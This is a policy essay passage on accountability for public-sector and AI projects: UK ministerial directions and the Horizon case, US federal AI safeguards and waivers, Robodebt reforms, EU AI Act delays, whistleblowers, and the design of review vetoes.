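In Britain, each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers to Parliament for how the department spends money. The accounting officer has to check that a major project is lawful, proper and good value, and that the department can carry it out accurately and on time. If the project fails one of these tests and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official should ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, which makes the minister accountable for the decision. Since 2011 the government has normally published these orders, according to its collection *Ministerial Directions*.

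Officials rarely ask for a direction. The Institute for Government (2021), a think tank, counted 19 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. It adds that ministers who receive such a warning normally choose another option. The rule may therefore have most of its effect in cases that never produce a direction, which makes it hard to evaluate. The published total may also be too low. Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, told Parliament that the Treasury does not publish information on confidential directions.

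A direction need not cause delay. *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little* (Starmer, 2026) shows that the prime minister issued one in February 2026 on the same day an official requested it. That case concerned a settlement payment, not technology.

A dispute over T-levels, new technical qualifications in England, shows how the rule can work when an official objects to a deadline. In May 2018 Jonathan Slater, the top official at the Department for Education, wrote that it would be "very challenging" to have the first three courses ready by 2020 to a consistently high standard. Burke reports in *Hinds refuses permanent secretary request to delay T-levels* that Slater wanted to wait until 2021, but the education secretary, Damian Hinds, kept the 2020 date. The department published Slater's letter and Hinds's reply a week after Slater wrote.

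Members of Parliament then questioned Slater about the risk. Slater replied that the timetable would work if every part went ahead "without any hiccups", as Offord reports in *Top mandarin admits to contingency concerns over T-levels*. Parliament had this warning more than two years before the first courses began, but colleges did not get the extra year.

### The benefits card and the Post Office

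The rule has also applied to a troubled computer project that did not involve AI. According to Smith's *Expenditure Authorisation*, officials sought 13 directions between May 1997 and the early 2000s, and two of them concerned a plan to pay benefits by magnetic card. In May 1996 the Benefits Agency and the Post Office had hired Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, to replace paper payment books for 17 million people and computerise about 19,000 post offices.

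The agency's department justified the card as a way to prevent fraud. Misuse of the paper books and cheques was costing taxpayers more than £150 million a year when the project began. According to the National Audit Office's *The Cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card project* (2000), the department did only limited work to check that its case for the card would still hold after a long delay. The plan allowed ten months to reach a live trial of the full system, but nearly three years later the project still had not reached one.

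In March 1995 the purchasers' team listed 224 risks, including almost all of those that later delayed the project. But the list did not show how likely each risk was or name anyone to manage it, and the National Audit Office found no evidence that anyone kept it up to date or actively used it.

In July 1998 an independent panel concluded that the system could work but was unlikely to operate nationally much before the end of 2001, three years late. Peter Mathison, who ran the Benefits Agency, was about to gain the right to end the contract and claim damages. Ministers wanted more time to decide, so Mathison asked for a direction to continue the work. He received one on 30 July and another on 15 September.

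Mathison (1999), in *BA/POCL Automation Project*, estimated that each year of delay cost about £100 million in lost fraud savings. A draft letter filed with that memo shows the department's funding already assumed savings of roughly that size from the end of 1998. Like Robodebt's planners, the department had committed itself to savings from a system that did not yet work.

Ministers dropped the card in May 1999. The department had paid only for services it had received, and it owed nothing for withdrawing. The second direction lapsed because officials had drafted it to last only until ministers decided. The rule worked fairly well at protecting the department's money.

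The rule did not protect the people who ran post offices. Ministers kept the other half of the project, which became the accounting system Horizon. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using its figures. Mathison had concluded that no further direction was necessary because the department was leaving that part of the project. In the same memo, he described the "narrow Departmental interests" that the accountability rules required him to protect. A colleague noted that the Post Office was now the "unwilling partner" in the deal. The risk had moved to an organisation outside Mathison's responsibility, and under the rule, nobody had to check that Horizon's accounts were right before the Post Office relied on them in court.

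### Testing and waivers in the US government

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave American federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. Vought directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget. A system counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person reviews that output.

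Before deploying such a system, an agency must

- test it in a way that reflects the results expected in real use
- write an impact assessment that covers the data, the possible harm, the cost and any expected savings
- have someone in the agency who did not help develop the system review that assessment
- get an official to sign for the remaining risk.

Afterwards, the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review and an appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them.

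The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary of the reasons. These are good conditions for an exception, but the officer has a conflict of interest because Vought also tells chief AI officers to "champion" their agencies' AI goals. MeriTalk quotes an official fact sheet that describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

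The independent reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, but that official can sign off despite them. Vought encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the AI project's results, so the person signing may well be the one who promised those results.

The definition of AI leaves another gap because it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. If a federal agency built a copy of Robodebt, these safeguards would not apply to it.

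### What happened at the April deadline

The deadline led some agencies to stop using systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage. It had also filled in the compliance details for the 90 still in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. We don't know whether any of the stopped systems had been harming people or whether staff had lost interest in them.

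Some agencies instead decided that their systems were no longer high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Both decisions may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails doesn't usually decide anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes all the requirements at once, so it is an easier way to avoid them than a waiver.

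Other agencies had not finished. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring arrangements as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information about an appeals process for its two remaining systems.

Five departments had posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop. They included Homeland Security, whose agents use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify, and Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA and the agency that runs Medicaid. Homeland Security had spent more than 50 days in a partial shutdown, but it had a year's notice. An agency that misses the deadline is supposed to switch the system off itself, so enforcement depends on the same agencies that ignore the rule.

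Hardly any agency reported a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought waivers might become more common and advised people to watch them. A low number could mean that agencies are meeting the requirements, or that they have found it easier to relabel a system or publish nothing.

### Australia's reforms after Robodebt

Australia already had two safeguards that could have stopped Robodebt, but the Cabinet paper left out the legal advice and a senior official misled the Ombudsman.

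The National Anti-Corruption Commission listed a rushed and unrealistic timetable among the main factors behind Mark Withnell's misconduct, along with a senior manager's unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver on time and within early cost estimates. This is better evidence than the budget dates alone that pressure shaped the scheme from the start. A project team can easily avoid a legal check if it decides when to ask for one. The commission also found that the staff developing Robodebt knew very little social security law and did not properly involve their own department's lawyers.

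The commission thinks that if someone had sought competent independent advice, the government would very probably have either changed the law before approving the scheme or not approved it at all. It therefore argues that an independent lawyer should have to confirm in writing that any such measure is lawful, and that ministers should receive the opinion with the proposal.

Its own evidence suggests that attaching the legal opinion may not be enough. In the six to eight weeks or so before the budget, the ministers on the Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time. They worked from summaries by the Department of Finance and usually paid little attention to the attached documents, so a legal opinion deep in an attachment could easily go unread. Keeping a proposal off the agenda until it has a favourable opinion would be safer, because the check would not depend on a tired minister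 noticing a problem.

The Royal Commission recommended changes in 2023, including independent legal advice on budget proposals and a duty on department heads to help the Ombudsman's investigations. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the budget and Ombudsman reforms were in place. A few of the 13 recommendations on government lawyers were still unfinished. This is the government's own account, and it does not show what officials will do when a legal opinion threatens a large saving.

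### Europe's delayed rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act covers companies as well as governments. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits, will have to manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the law required, much as American states had to guess the Medicaid rules.

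Companies can keep launching AI for recruitment while the duties are postponed and they wait for the standards. The Act also largely exempts systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must eventually make their systems comply anyway. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch before the duties begin, and postponing that date lets more systems qualify.

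### Workers and whistleblowers

Employees often learn before managers do that a system isn't working, but they need some power to act on what they know. At Commonwealth Bank, the union's case at a tribunal helped reverse 45 job cuts. German law goes further for technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer can't introduce it without the agreement of the works council, which represents the staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

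These rights belong to workers, so they protect the public only when the two groups want the same thing. Call-centre staff who say that a chatbot can't do the work are defending both their jobs and their customers' interests. If a benefits agency introduces faulty software without cutting jobs, its staff have less reason to fight it, and the claimants have no say in the decision.

Whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing employees who report a danger. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at companies that build the most advanced AI. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone who reports that an ordinary benefits system is wrongly refusing 20 claims a month would have to rely on more general employment law.

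Protecting people who raise concerns from punishment also doesn't ensure that anyone listens to them. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese accused the previous government's ministers of dismissing or ignoring concerns that public servants, victims and lawyers had raised for almost five years. Albanese was a political opponent of those ministers, but the length of time is not in dispute.

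Barkett and colleagues suggest copying two institutions from American aviation. One is a confidential reporting system, which lets pilots and others report safety problems without proving that anyone was at fault and helps investigators notice a pattern before an accident. The other is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator and publishes its findings in full. Neither institution can stop a launch, but both make it harder for a company to keep a known problem secret.

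### Penalties for AI that does not exist

Regulators can also punish a company for claiming that its AI does something it can't. Presto Automation sold American restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. People had intervened in the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine, partly because the company was in poor financial condition.

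The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, brought a case against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

Such cases may deter companies from claiming capabilities their products don't have, but they do little about sincere overconfidence. Presto made a false claim about what its product already did. If a company instead forecasts that AI will let it cut 5,000 jobs by 2028, US securities law generally protects the forecast if it comes with suitable warnings, and investors can't usually win damages merely because it was wrong. Customers who wait longer because the staff have gone have even less of a claim under securities law, which exists to protect investors.

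### Why some vetoes hold

Whether a launch goes ahead by default matters a great deal. Suppose an independent engineer would notice 80% of serious faults. If launches go ahead unless the engineer objects, the engineer might speak up about half of those faults, and managers might accept half of the objections. The check would then stop only 20% of faulty launches (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If every launch needs the engineer's signature, the check could stop up to 80%. The real figure would be lower, because an engineer who fears losing their job may sign anyway. That is why the accident board wanted headquarters to fund NASA's technical authority separately from the shuttle programme.

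The engineer also has to see the evidence directly. The Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt had legal powers and was independent of the departments, but relied on them to explain the legal advice. If the investigators had obtained officials' original instructions to the lawyers, they could have seen that the advice applied to the scheme as it actually ran. A reviewer of an AI system similarly needs the raw test results and a sample of real cases, as well as the project team's summary.

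A reviewer with an absolute veto and no responsibility for the schedule has little reason to accept even a small risk, because they get the blame if a system hurts people but not if it arrives a year late. That caution would make people wait longer for a faster service. There are good reasons to let a minister or chief executive overrule the reviewer, as long as a named person is responsible for the override and the people at risk can find out about it.

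The order should also expire. The direction that kept the benefits card running lasted only until ministers had decided what to do. An agency could do the same with an AI system that narrowly misses its target, by publishing an order that lets it handle 5% of cases for three months. If nobody signs a new order by then, the system stops and staff take the cases back.
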